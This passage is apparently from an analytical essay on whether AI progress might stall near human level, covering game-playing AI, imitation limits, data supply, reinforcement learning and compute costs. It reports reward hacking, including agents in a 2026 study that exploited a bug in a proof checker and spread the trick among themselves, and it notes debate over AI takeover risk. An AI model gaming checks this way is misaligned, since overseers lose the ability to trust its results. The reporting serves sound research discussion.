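The best human performance can also rise as people learn from AI. AI Impacts suspects that Carlsen's record would be lower if top players had not learned from programs. The essayist Karlsson writes that Go professionals similarly improved once they could study Leela Zero, an open-source program that displayed its reasoning. In chess, this effect is small compared with how much the programs have improved since.

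### Go and the choice of a lower marker

Go ranks run from 30 kyu, for beginners, through lower kyu numbers to the amateur dan grades and then the professional ones. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first Go program to 1968. Early programs had no ratings because they did not enter tournaments, but informed guesses place them above human beginners by 1987. They were still weak ten years later. Scott Alexander recalls in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) that the best program of 1997 won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start.

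As late as September 2015, no Go program had beaten a professional on equal terms. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Three games are too few to settle who is stronger, but in October 2017 DeepMind revealed a version that won 89 of 100 games against the one Ke Jie had faced. Grace reasons that if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would have won more than half.

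AI took more than thirty years to go from beginner to champion at Go. MIRI is also correct that within about a year, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. The two figures differ because the first counts from beginner level and the second from the level of the weakest professionals.

Comparing people who had all trained hard would test Yudkowsky's claim better than comparing a beginner with a champion, who differ mostly in training. His village idiot and Einstein differ in their brains. On one rough guess, the median person could reach a few amateur dan grades with hard training, and a handicap of about ten stones would separate an unusually bad player from the best. Also on that guess, each doubling of a program's size is worth about one stone, so crossing the range would take ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase in size. If effective compute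 had to grow by the same factor, this would take three years at tenfold annual growth. It would probably take longer, because larger programs also need more training. In the earlier illustration with ten orders of magnitude, a range three orders wide had a 30% chance of containing the point where progress stops.

### Attempts to explain the conflict

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's data, and he considered four explanations for the conflict. The first, which Grace proposed, is harmful mutations. These explain why people vary, but Alexander thought they didn't resolve the main puzzle, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems far larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

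Alexander suggested that brains may not be built for chess. He compared them to a powerful computer that a child's parents have locked to run only Minecraft, so she has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks. If most people play chess by some such clumsy method, the worst of them play about as badly as possible, and the human range covers nearly every level below the champion. Alexander doubted this explanation because evolution equipped people with the skills needed for driving, yet self-driving cars had spent years between the worst and the best drivers. The quick crossing in photograph labelling fits the idea better, though its markers are weak.

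He also considered uneven ability, since a program's strengths and weaknesses on a task could average out to a result within the human range. Alexander agreed that this happens but was surprised that the average fell within that range so often. One of his readers suggested that this is because people stage contests between humans and machines only when both have a chance.

Alexander's last explanation is that humans are so far above other animals that even the variation among humans is large. On an imaginary scale where mice score 10 and chimpanzees 20, the village idiot might score 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. AI that climbed this scale at a steady rate would spend most of its time inside the human range. He offers some weak support from brain size. In a sample of 46 men, brain volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That difference of 450 is not much smaller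 than the 550 between the smallest of these brains and a large chimpanzee brain, which is 500 cubic centimetres.

He thought this explained the data best, though he found it hard to believe. If he was right, and evolution produced such a large difference from chimpanzees in so short a time, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. AI with such a design could then cross the human range much faster than chess programs did.

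### From single tasks to general systems

Most of these cases are games, and a general system might behave differently. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, argues that combining many skills would not make the crossing much faster if each skill crosses the human range gradually and at a different time. Suppose a job needs ten skills, each skill takes twenty years to cross the range, and a new one enters it every two years. The last skill leaves the range 38 years after the first entered, so the whole set takes nearly twice as long as any single skill.

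But in many jobs the weakest skill holds back the rest. In this example the last skill enters the human range in year 18, when the first is about to leave it. Until then the system may be nearly useless for the job. After that, each improvement in the last skill lets the system make more use of the others, and the strongest skills can make up for the weakest. Performance on the job could then go from poor to superhuman in less than twenty years, even though no skill improved suddenly.

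Grace herself gives reasons why general AI might cross the human range faster than game programs. Chess programs gain only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, while she estimates that human brains gain about 300 points per doubling in size. She starts from a correlation of roughly one third between brain size and intelligence, so a doubling in size, which is about seven standard deviations, would correspond to about two standard deviations of intelligence. She then converts these into Elo points using a guess from a book on chess talent, though she calls each correlation problematic.

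A beginner's 800 points is 2,082 points below the human record. Taken at face value, the chess programs' rate means crossing that gap would take 35 to 69 doublings, while the brain's rate means it would take only seven. If effective compute grew tenfold a year and each doubling of it counted as one of these doublings, the crossing would take ten to twenty-one years at the chess programs' rate and about two years at the brain's.

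Grace also suggested that hardware might have driven most of the progress in games, while better algorithms or more data might drive progress in general AI. The claim about hardware looks too strong for chess. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30–50% of the gains to computing power and 50–70% to better algorithms, based on matches between older and newer versions of one program.

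General systems have since provided some direct evidence. Yudkowsky has conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein, though he still holds his view of how much room there is above that. He adds that the crossing took less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI arguably reached the village-idiot level only in 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1. But this describes how capable AI appears overall, and its weaker skills have not yet crossed the range.

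### The dispute over a near-human period

MIRI's essay *The Problem* reopened the argument by claiming, in the version debated online, that AI vastly outstrips humans at a task as soon as it can do it at all, or very soon afterwards. Critics answered that this was false for chess, Go, mathematics, essays, programming and even recognising dogs in photographs, where the transition took years and sometimes decades. The claim was nearly true for Go only if "doing" Go meant beating one of the world's top thousand professionals.

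A supporter of the essay agreed that the sentence exaggerated and proposed a milder version, that once AI can compete with human professionals at a task, people usually cannot keep up for more than a handful of years. The crossing times support this for Go and Jeopardy, but less well for other tasks. AI Impacts puts professional level in chess at a rating of about 2200, and programs improving by 58 points a year would have needed about twelve years to get from there to the human record. For eye disease, AI took twenty years to cross the last short part of the human range.

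The two sides disagreed about whether a few years with near-human systems would make much difference to the danger from stronger ones, but neither predicted a plateau. The critics thought it would, because people would have clear warning and could use these systems for safety research and defence. One critic judged that three years with such systems would make an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, about a third as likely.

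The essay's defenders replied that the first system able to take over would differ in important ways from every system people had safely tested, whether it arrived after a day or a decade. The critics agreed that some risk would remain but said this did not show the safeguards would probably fail. Engineers often test a machine in one setting and use it successfully in another, so the defenders needed to show which differences would make the earlier tests misleading.

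## Whether systems trained on human work and human judgement can exceed it

Of the proposed barriers, dependence on people gives the clearest reason why progress might stop at human level in particular. A system that learns from human work and from human graders' corrections might stop improving once it has learned everything people can teach it.

### Next-token prediction and the imitation ceiling

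Developers first train a language model to predict text. They divide a huge collection of writing into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model uses the preceding tokens to estimate the probability of each possible next token. If it gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to minimize the average penalty.

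The average penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose 70% of the people who answer a question in writing get it right, and 30% make the same mistake. The best predictor gives the right answer a probability of 70%. A model that was certain of the right answer would get an enormous penalty whenever someone wrote the wrong one.

The imitation ceiling is the claim that a system trained to reproduce human work cannot exceed the humans who produced it. The reasoning is that more data and computing power would make the model a more accurate copy of human writers, including their mistakes, and a perfect copy would write exactly as well as they do.

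The reasoning is right about what this training rewards, but it treats the human writers as one person and assumes that people will use the model's probabilities unchanged.

### Predicting many people, and combining them

Yudkowsky has pointed out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a textbook prints a very large number followed by its two prime factors. The author only had to multiply the factors, but a model predicting the text sees the product first and has to factor it, which is much harder. Similarly, a scientist only has to report what the instruments showed, while a model has to work out the result from the description of the experiment. Perfect prediction would therefore require abilities that no writer has.

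However, this shows only that the training rewards such abilities. Models may not acquire them, because passages of this kind are a small part of all writing, and a model can usually reduce its penalty more easily by learning style and common facts. Even a model with superhuman abilities would not show them by default, because the most likely continuation of an amateur's essay is more amateur writing.

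A model can exceed a human expert more easily in breadth of knowledge than in depth. It is trained to predict text written by chemists, statisticians, lawyers and programmers, so it could solve a problem that needs both a chemist's knowledge and a statistician's without being better than either in their own field.

Combining people can also remove some of their mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this by training models to predict the next move in records of online chess games. They used only games by players rated up to 1000 for one model, up to 1300 for another and up to 1500 for a third. The first two models played at about 1500, well above anyone whose games they had seen. The third did not clearly exceed its players, which the researchers put down to less variety in its data. (Online ratings are not directly comparable with the tournament ratings of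 champions.)

The improvement came from how the researchers chose moves from the model's probabilities. Suppose that 40% of weak players find the best move in a position, and the rest split evenly among six bad moves. A faithful imitator would play a bad move 60% of the time. But the researchers can lower a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the model would play the best move about 73% of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero, that share would approach 100%. This is like taking a vote among the players, in which the best move wins because their mistakes are spread across different moves.

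A vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the voters share. If 60% of the players fall into the same trap, a model at low temperature will fall into it every time. Voting also helps little with a move that hardly anyone would consider. The experiment shows that the imitation ceiling does not hold as a strict rule, but a rating of 1500 is still well inside the human range. Voting raises the ceiling from the average contributor towards the best, and it gives little reason to expect a system far better than all of them.

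### The data wall

The usual way to get a better predictor is to train a larger model on more text, but the supply of text is limited. Genewein and colleagues call it undeniable that models are growing faster than the supply of useful new text. They cite Villalobos and colleagues (2024), who estimated, with a wide margin of error, that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by humans, and expected developers to have used it all sometime between 2026 and 2032. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. If training sets grew by a factor of two and a half each year from there, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in a little over three years. Images, audio and video would extend the supply, but people may not produce those fast enough either.

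This data wall would hold back one route to greater ability, but there is no special reason to expect it to stop AI at human level, because the amount people have written does not depend on how much a model can learn from it. The wall matters here mainly because of what developers would have to use instead.

The obvious substitute for human writing is text that models write themselves. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tested the crudest version, in which each generation of a small language model learned from the previous generation's output, and found that the text became steadily worse. In one example, a passage about medieval church architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours by the ninth generation.

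When each generation of systems learns only from text written by the previous one, rare ideas disappear first. If an idea appears in one of every thousand sentences, and each generation learns from a sample of a thousand sentences, there is a 37% chance that the sample does not contain the idea. Once one generation has lost it, no later generation can get it back. Errors also accumulate, because each generation copies the mistakes of the last and adds its own.

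Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original human data in each round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept all the earlier data and added the generated text to it, as happens on the internet, and the degradation stopped growing. They also proved for a simple statistical model that the error stays below a fixed limit if data accumulate, but keeps rising if each generation's data replaces the previous generation's.

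A model can train on its own output without getting worse and still not improve. It can learn something new from that output only if something has made the output better than what the model normally produces. Genewein and colleagues suggest using extra computing power to improve the output, for example by letting a model search through many possible answers, and then training the next model on the results. The new model would produce immediately what the old one needed a long search to find, and could start its own search from there.

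### How AlphaGo Zero learned without human games

The Go program AlphaGo Zero is the clearest demonstration of this method. DeepMind gave it the rules of Go and a neural network whose internal numbers were random, so it began by playing nonsense. Training then repeated four steps:

1. The network looks at a position and estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win.
2. A search program uses these estimates to explore about 1,600 continuations. Because it looks ahead, its choice of move is usually better than the network's first guess.
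3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules determine who has won.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first guesses move closer to the choices of the search, and its forecasts closer to the actual results.

The last step reduces (z − v)² − Σ π log p, a formula that uses no human moves. Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), v is the network's forecast of that result, π is the share of the search that went to each move, and p is the probability the network gave that move.

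DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player after three days of training, in which it played 4.9 million games against itself. It then won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol (Silver et al., 2017). The DeepMind researchers also trained a similar network to predict the moves of strong human players. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it played worse. In Go, then, imitating humans limited how well a system could play, and training without human examples removed that limit.

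AlphaGo Zero had three advantages that are absent from most work, including writing an essay or diagnosing a patient. It could simulate Go perfectly and with very little computation, every game had a definite result, and its opponent always matched its level, so the task grew harder as it improved.

### Verifiable rewards

A computer can check language models' answers to some tasks. For example, it may compare a number with the known solution, run a program's tests or submit a proof to a proof checker. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that rewards based on such checks, called "verifiable rewards", are one reason reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) became central to models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

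In a typical version, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and the checker gives each correct solution a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. Training then makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, decides how strongly to adjust each solution by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two solutions out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct solution has a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

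The Chinese company DeepSeek applied this in 2025 to a model that had learned only to predict text. It gave the model no human examples of step-by-step reasoning. The model's single-attempt accuracy on a well-known American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. The people who set the problems still knew the answers.

Unlike text prediction, this does not require the model to imitate human reasoning. But the model starts from what it has learned from human writing, and some researchers doubt that the training takes it much further.

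### Whether the training adds ability or brings it out

The sceptical side of this dispute relies on *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which compares models before and after training with verifiable rewards. It measures pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models do better with few attempts, but the original models catch up and overtake them with tens or hundreds.

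A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts will probably fail if it gets one try, but has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries. If training raises the rate to 80%, the model becomes far more useful without solving anything it couldn't sometimes solve before. The comparison suggests that training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent in this way, and even makes some rare ones disappear. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites more recent work by Morris and colleagues (2026) for a similar conclusion, that training mainly activates or rearranges abilities the model already had.

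*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) replies that pass@k is a bad measure because it rewards luck. If an answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses have a 63% chance of including it. The paper counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and on this measure the trained models do better for every number of attempts. This is a good objection to the original comparison, although judgements about whether the reasoning is correct may be wrong.

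*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts part of the sceptics' case and explains it. When every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from it, yet the paper points out that these are exactly the problems that would extend the model's ability. It proposes a curriculum of problems chosen so that the model has some successes to build on. If that is right, the limit comes from the standard way of training and not from verifiable rewards as such. AlphaGo Zero did not have this problem, because in self-play one side wins every game of Go.

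The distinction between adding an ability and bringing it out is also less clear for long answers. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability. If it had a 90% chance of choosing each correct token in a particular proof of 1,000 tokens, its chance of writing the whole proof would be about 1 in 10⁴⁶. The proof would in some sense already be in the model, but no one could obtain it by repeated sampling. Training that made the proof a likely answer would, for practical purposes, have added an ability.

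Even if the sceptics are right that training only makes rare successes common, those successes can be better than anything in the human data, and a reliable checker can pick them out. Whether AI can exceed human level therefore depends more on whether such a checker exists than on whether the sceptics are right.

### The grading problem

For most tasks, people have to grade the answers. Developers collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

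Training on human judgement can take a system some way past human performance, because judging is often easier than doing. For example, people can check a completed sudoku that they could not have solved. But this advantage fades as the work gets harder to follow. Once people cannot tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, training no longer favours the correct one, and it will favour the false one if that is easier to produce or more pleasant to read.

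An imperfect grader does the most harm on the hardest problems. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and also one wrong answer in ten. When the model is right half the time, about 91% of the rewarded answers are correct. When the model is right once in a hundred attempts, only about 9% are, and training mostly reinforces mistakes. The same grader can therefore work well for years and then fail when developers move on to problems the system rarely solves.

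Automatic graders have their own weaknesses. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) notes that simple rules do not extend to complex tasks, and that both hand-written rewards and reward models are open to reward hacking, where a system gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For instance, a program could pass its tests by recognising them and printing the expected output.

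Genewein and colleagues describe a study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), who had a group of AI agents prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. As the problems became harder, one agent discovered a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents told their peers that this was cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no means of stopping it. So even in mathematics, where checking is unusually reliable, what a system learns depends on the quality of the checker.

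Researchers have proposed several ways to grade work that people cannot judge alone, such as having AI assistants point out errors to human graders or dividing a difficult judgement into parts that people can check. There is also some evidence that a model can outperform a weaker model that supplies its training labels. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels, some of them wrong, from a model at the level of GPT-2. On language tasks GPT-4 performed at around the level of GPT-3.5. It could outperform the weaker model because it already understood the tasks, and the labels mostly indicated which one to do. This is encouraging, but it is not clear that it would carry over to systems more capable than any human, whose knowledge could not come from human text in the same way.

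The grading problem is the best candidate for a barrier at human level. It directly affects training with human feedback, its effects grow as systems approach the limits of human judgement, and more computing power does not remove it. It also varies greatly between fields, so AI might pass the best humans in programming and mathematics while staying close to them in history or business strategy, where nobody can quickly find out who was right.

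### Lerchner's abstraction barrier

Even with unlimited data and perfect grading, AI might still run into the abstraction barrier. Genewein and colleagues observe that current models learn from text in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force and cause. If the models can only recombine these concepts, their superhuman results come only from speed and memory.

They illustrate this with a model trained on as much text as a modern one, but text whose only science dates from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar test, in which a system would have to derive general relativity from what Einstein knew in the early 1900s. In 2025 he said AI clearly could not do it.

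The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because no human went from pre-Newtonian science to general relativity either. That took more than two centuries, many people and many new observations, so a model's failure to do it would not distinguish AI from people. A fairer test would be whether the model could take the first step and find Newton's laws.

The philosophical argument behind the abstraction barrier comes from *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026), which is about consciousness. The voltages in a computer vary continuously, and they count as zeros and ones only because somebody has decided which are which. Lerchner generalises this to argue that symbols require an experiencing "mapmaker" who divides the physical world into meaningful states. He concludes that running a program cannot by itself produce experience. The abstraction barrier extends the idea to discovery, since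 a system that only manipulates symbols would then be unable to make new basic ones.

Most of the published criticism concerns consciousness. *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls it absurd to think machine consciousness is impossible, because biological brains are not magical. Other critics hold that computation is a physical process with real causes and effects and needs no mapmaker. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends Lerchner against them. It argues that if two physically different machines can run the same computation, the computation must be something abstract that they share, and someone has to decide which machines count as running it.

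Neither side of this debate settles whether AI can discover new concepts. Lerchner says that computers can simulate the behaviour of a conscious being without having its experience. If a computer could simulate a physicist who forms a new concept, its theory would be as useful as the physicist's, whether or not the computer had experienced anything. Establishing the abstraction barrier would take a further argument that simulation must fail at this kind of thinking, and Lerchner's argument about consciousness does not provide one.

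A small example on the other side predates the dispute. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (Ried, Eva and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple learning program that develops abstract concepts by interacting with its environment and uses them in new situations. The researchers chose their own practical definition of having a concept, and a hidden variable in a small artificial world is much simpler than gravity. Still, the example shows that a program can, in principle, learn a useful category that nobody has named.

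A weaker and more plausible version of the barrier is that training on human text gives models little practice at forming concepts. This would be a flaw in current methods, and training through direct contact with the world might correct it.

### Open mathematical problems as a test

Mathematics is the best available test of these claims. If mathematicians have failed to solve a problem for decades, the training text contains no solution, so a system that solves it has done more than repeat human work. According to De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the first of the year's major results came in May 2026, when AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. Many more followed, and some were checked much more carefully than others.

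The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has been checked the most thoroughly. A formal proof can go wrong by proving a slightly different statement from the intended one. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Two of the programs that checked the proof itself have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files himself and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, reduced the 17 million lines to about 76,000, and the shorter version also passed.

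OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, and it released a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the two did not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster claimed a stronger result, for a fluid with no outside force acting on it, but their proof depends on a numerical certificate that was still unreleased when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* described it.

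Other claims had weaker support in late November:

- OpenAI and Anthropic both announced disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one announced, and that AI models did the comparison between Anthropic's printed proof and its Lean version.
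- OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, but withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered it.
- Nobody had checked OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). The number theorist Dongryul Kim said he did not know whether anyone understood it.

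The verified results are enough to reject the imitation ceiling for mathematics, but it is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to AI. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann Hypothesis and steered the work towards a simpler problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, and Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in those parts. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic suggested OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work on Navier–Stokes, which the company denies.

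OpenAI's October release is better evidence about what a system can do alone. It contained 722 manuscripts with 372 groups of results, and one agent answering one prompt produced nearly all of them, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The model had tried about 4,000 problems. If each group of results corresponds to one problem, it made publishable progress on roughly one in eleven, and some of those results may turn out to contain errors. No mathematician has a record like this across so many areas, but one would also expect such a record from a very fast, broad system that fails most of the time.

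These successes are much weaker evidence about the abstraction barrier. People posed every problem on the list, in terms that people had defined. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it builds on structures that humans created. Genewein and colleagues classify AI's new theorems as exploration within concepts supplied by people. Alpöge does not yet claim that his proof contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere. Others have begun to look for them. Rubinstein has written a still-incomplete 265-page guide to the argument, and Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page account of its central logic on 2 December (MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026)). An AI-invented definition that mathematicians found useful enough to adopt would be better evidence against the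 barrier.

These results also don't show that AI can surpass the best humans where no automatic checker exists. A model that produces a thousand proofs, only one of them correct, is extremely useful if a computer can find the correct one overnight. But if a model proposed a thousand drugs, doctors would have to run a thousand trials to find the one that worked.

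## Limits on chips, power and money

Better ways of checking AI's work might let it go on learning past the limits of human judgement, but training and checking both need computing power. Chips, electricity and money are scarce, and spending on computing power can't keep growing at its present rate for long. This could slow AI considerably. It is less likely to hold AI at human level, because the point at which these resources run short has little to do with human ability.

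### How fast each part grows

Genewein and colleagues estimate growth in effective compute using yearly factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms, which multiply to 11.25 before rounding. The hardware factor draws on six decades of data, while the other two draw on about ten years.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, gives almost the same figure for chips, a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Computation per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

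The cost of the largest training runs has been growing about 3.5-fold a year, and the computation they use about fivefold. Spending on AI chips as a whole has grown more slowly. The combined computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Better chips account for a factor of 1.49, which leaves growth in spending of about 1.7-fold a year.

If both trends continue, the largest training runs will double their share of the world's new chips every year. If they started at 1% of the supply (an illustrative figure), they would need all of it within seven years. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier systems, so the share can still rise, but not for very long.

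Estimates of algorithmic progress vary more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three of them. Epoch found that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4, and Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated about 3. Genewein and colleagues also cite a newer estimate of 6. Epoch AI explains that some of the gain comes from better training data rather than better algorithms, and that part could run into the data wall or the grading problem.

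If better algorithms triple effective compute each year, it grows about 15-fold a year for the largest training runs and 7.5-fold for all new chips combined. Tenfold is a reasonable figure between the two. The 7.5-fold rate is a better guide to sustainable growth, since the largest training runs can't grow faster than the chip supply forever.

### Chips, memory and electricity

Growth in the supply of new chips has slowed a good deal since 2023, when supply grew about sixfold, but it is still very fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, a type of AI chip, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips.

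Memory can run short before computing power does. Chips must read the model's internal numbers from memory to write each token of an answer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model whose trillion numbers fill 500 gigabytes. While the model writes, the chips spend more time moving data than calculating. Serving many users together helps because the chips can read the model once for all of them, but they must also reread each user's text. AI agents that work with long documents therefore reach the memory limit first. Genewein and colleagues warn of a similar problem in very large systems, where moving data between chips could take so long that each added chip helps less.

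Epoch estimated in May that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. At those rates, demand nearly triples relative to supply each year. Epoch calls the figures highly uncertain, and the capacity to run agents has since grown faster than expected, by 4.6 times in a year. Still, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was short of servers and that paying customers were hitting usage limits and outages.

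This kind of shortage makes developers choose between serving customers and training new models, which slows progress. It also raises prices and gives chipmakers a reason to expand, so the shortage tends to shrink over time.

A data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the electricity use of a million American homes, takes about two years to build. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. In posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch expects no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027, with growth returning to its earlier trend around the end of that year. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If AI progress slows in early 2027, this pause in the growth of the largest sites will be one possible reason, unrelated to human ability.

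Electricity use grows more slowly than computing power because chips are also becoming more efficient. *But won't we run out of data*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the improvement at about 40% a year for leading chips. At that rate, if the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the electricity they need grows about 1.8-fold. Grids cannot sustain that growth indefinitely either. But if the electricity supply stopped growing, developers could still replace old chips with more efficient ones and increase the computation they get from the same power by about 40% a year.

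### How long spending can grow

Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. If it grew by DeepMind's factor of 2.5 each year, it would reach $39 trillion in four years, about a third of the world's current annual output. At the slower factor of 1.7, it would reach about $8 trillion. Either way, growth in spending has to slow within several years, whatever AI can do by then.

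Investors might stop funding expansion sooner. The Information cites an estimate by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. The Information puts the investment needed by 2030 at almost $7 trillion and describes capital as the main bottleneck. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) takes Anthropic's experience as a sign that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, even though the largest developers plan to spend far more than they earn in profit.

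AI companies' revenue is growing fast enough to explain why investors keep investing. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in three months.

These sums are still small compared with the spending. An industry that spends $1 trillion a year must eventually take in at least that much, and OpenAI's $40 billion is 4% of it. Much of the equipment serves other businesses, and OpenAI alone would pass $1 trillion if its revenue tripled for three more years, but few companies of any size have grown at anything like that rate. Axios points out that developers also have to buy much of their capacity before they know what demand will be. If they all overestimate demand at the same time,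 a slump in investment is quite likely.

### Five years without growth in spending

Suppose investors keep spending at today's level but never raise it. The table uses DeepMind's factors to show how much effective compute would grow.

| What keeps improving | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 11.25 times | About 180,000 times |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5 times | About 1,800 times |
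| Hardware, with algorithms at half speed | 2.6 times | About 120 times |
| Hardware only | 1.5 times | 7.6 times |

If spending stopped growing, five years would bring roughly as much progress as three years do now. The thousandfold increase used in the earlier rough estimate for Go would take four and a half years instead of three.

The table slightly understates the growth in hardware, because even flat spending adds new chips to the ones already in use. If the supply had been growing 2.5-fold a year before spending levelled off, and no chips wore out, the world's total computing power would grow about thirteenfold in five years, not 7.6-fold.

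It may overstate the growth from algorithms. Researchers test new algorithms by training models with them, and some ideas that help small models do nothing for large ones. Shah and colleagues noted that the pace of algorithmic progress has closely followed investment, but both have risen together for ten years, so it is hard to tell whether investment drove the progress. The table therefore includes a row in which algorithms improve at half speed, by a factor of the square root of 3, or about 1.7, a year.

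Even if spending stayed level, the computation available for experiments would still rise each year as chips improved. A sharp fall in spending would slow progress more, because developers would probably keep serving paying customers and cut experiments first. Those cuts would also hold back any AI systems doing the research. Chipmakers would have less money to develop better chips, since they pay for each new generation largely with sales of the last one.

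Meanwhile, existing abilities would become cheap. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if costs fall fourfold a year, a task that costs $1 billion in computation today will cost about $250,000 in six years. Lower costs would also let people run many more copies of a system.

### Power laws and equal steps

How much ability all this computation buys is a separate question. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, takes it up in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He starts from measurements that OpenAI published in 2020, which relate a language model's loss (its average penalty for wrong predictions) to the computation used in training. The relationship is a power law,

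L = k · C^(−0.05),

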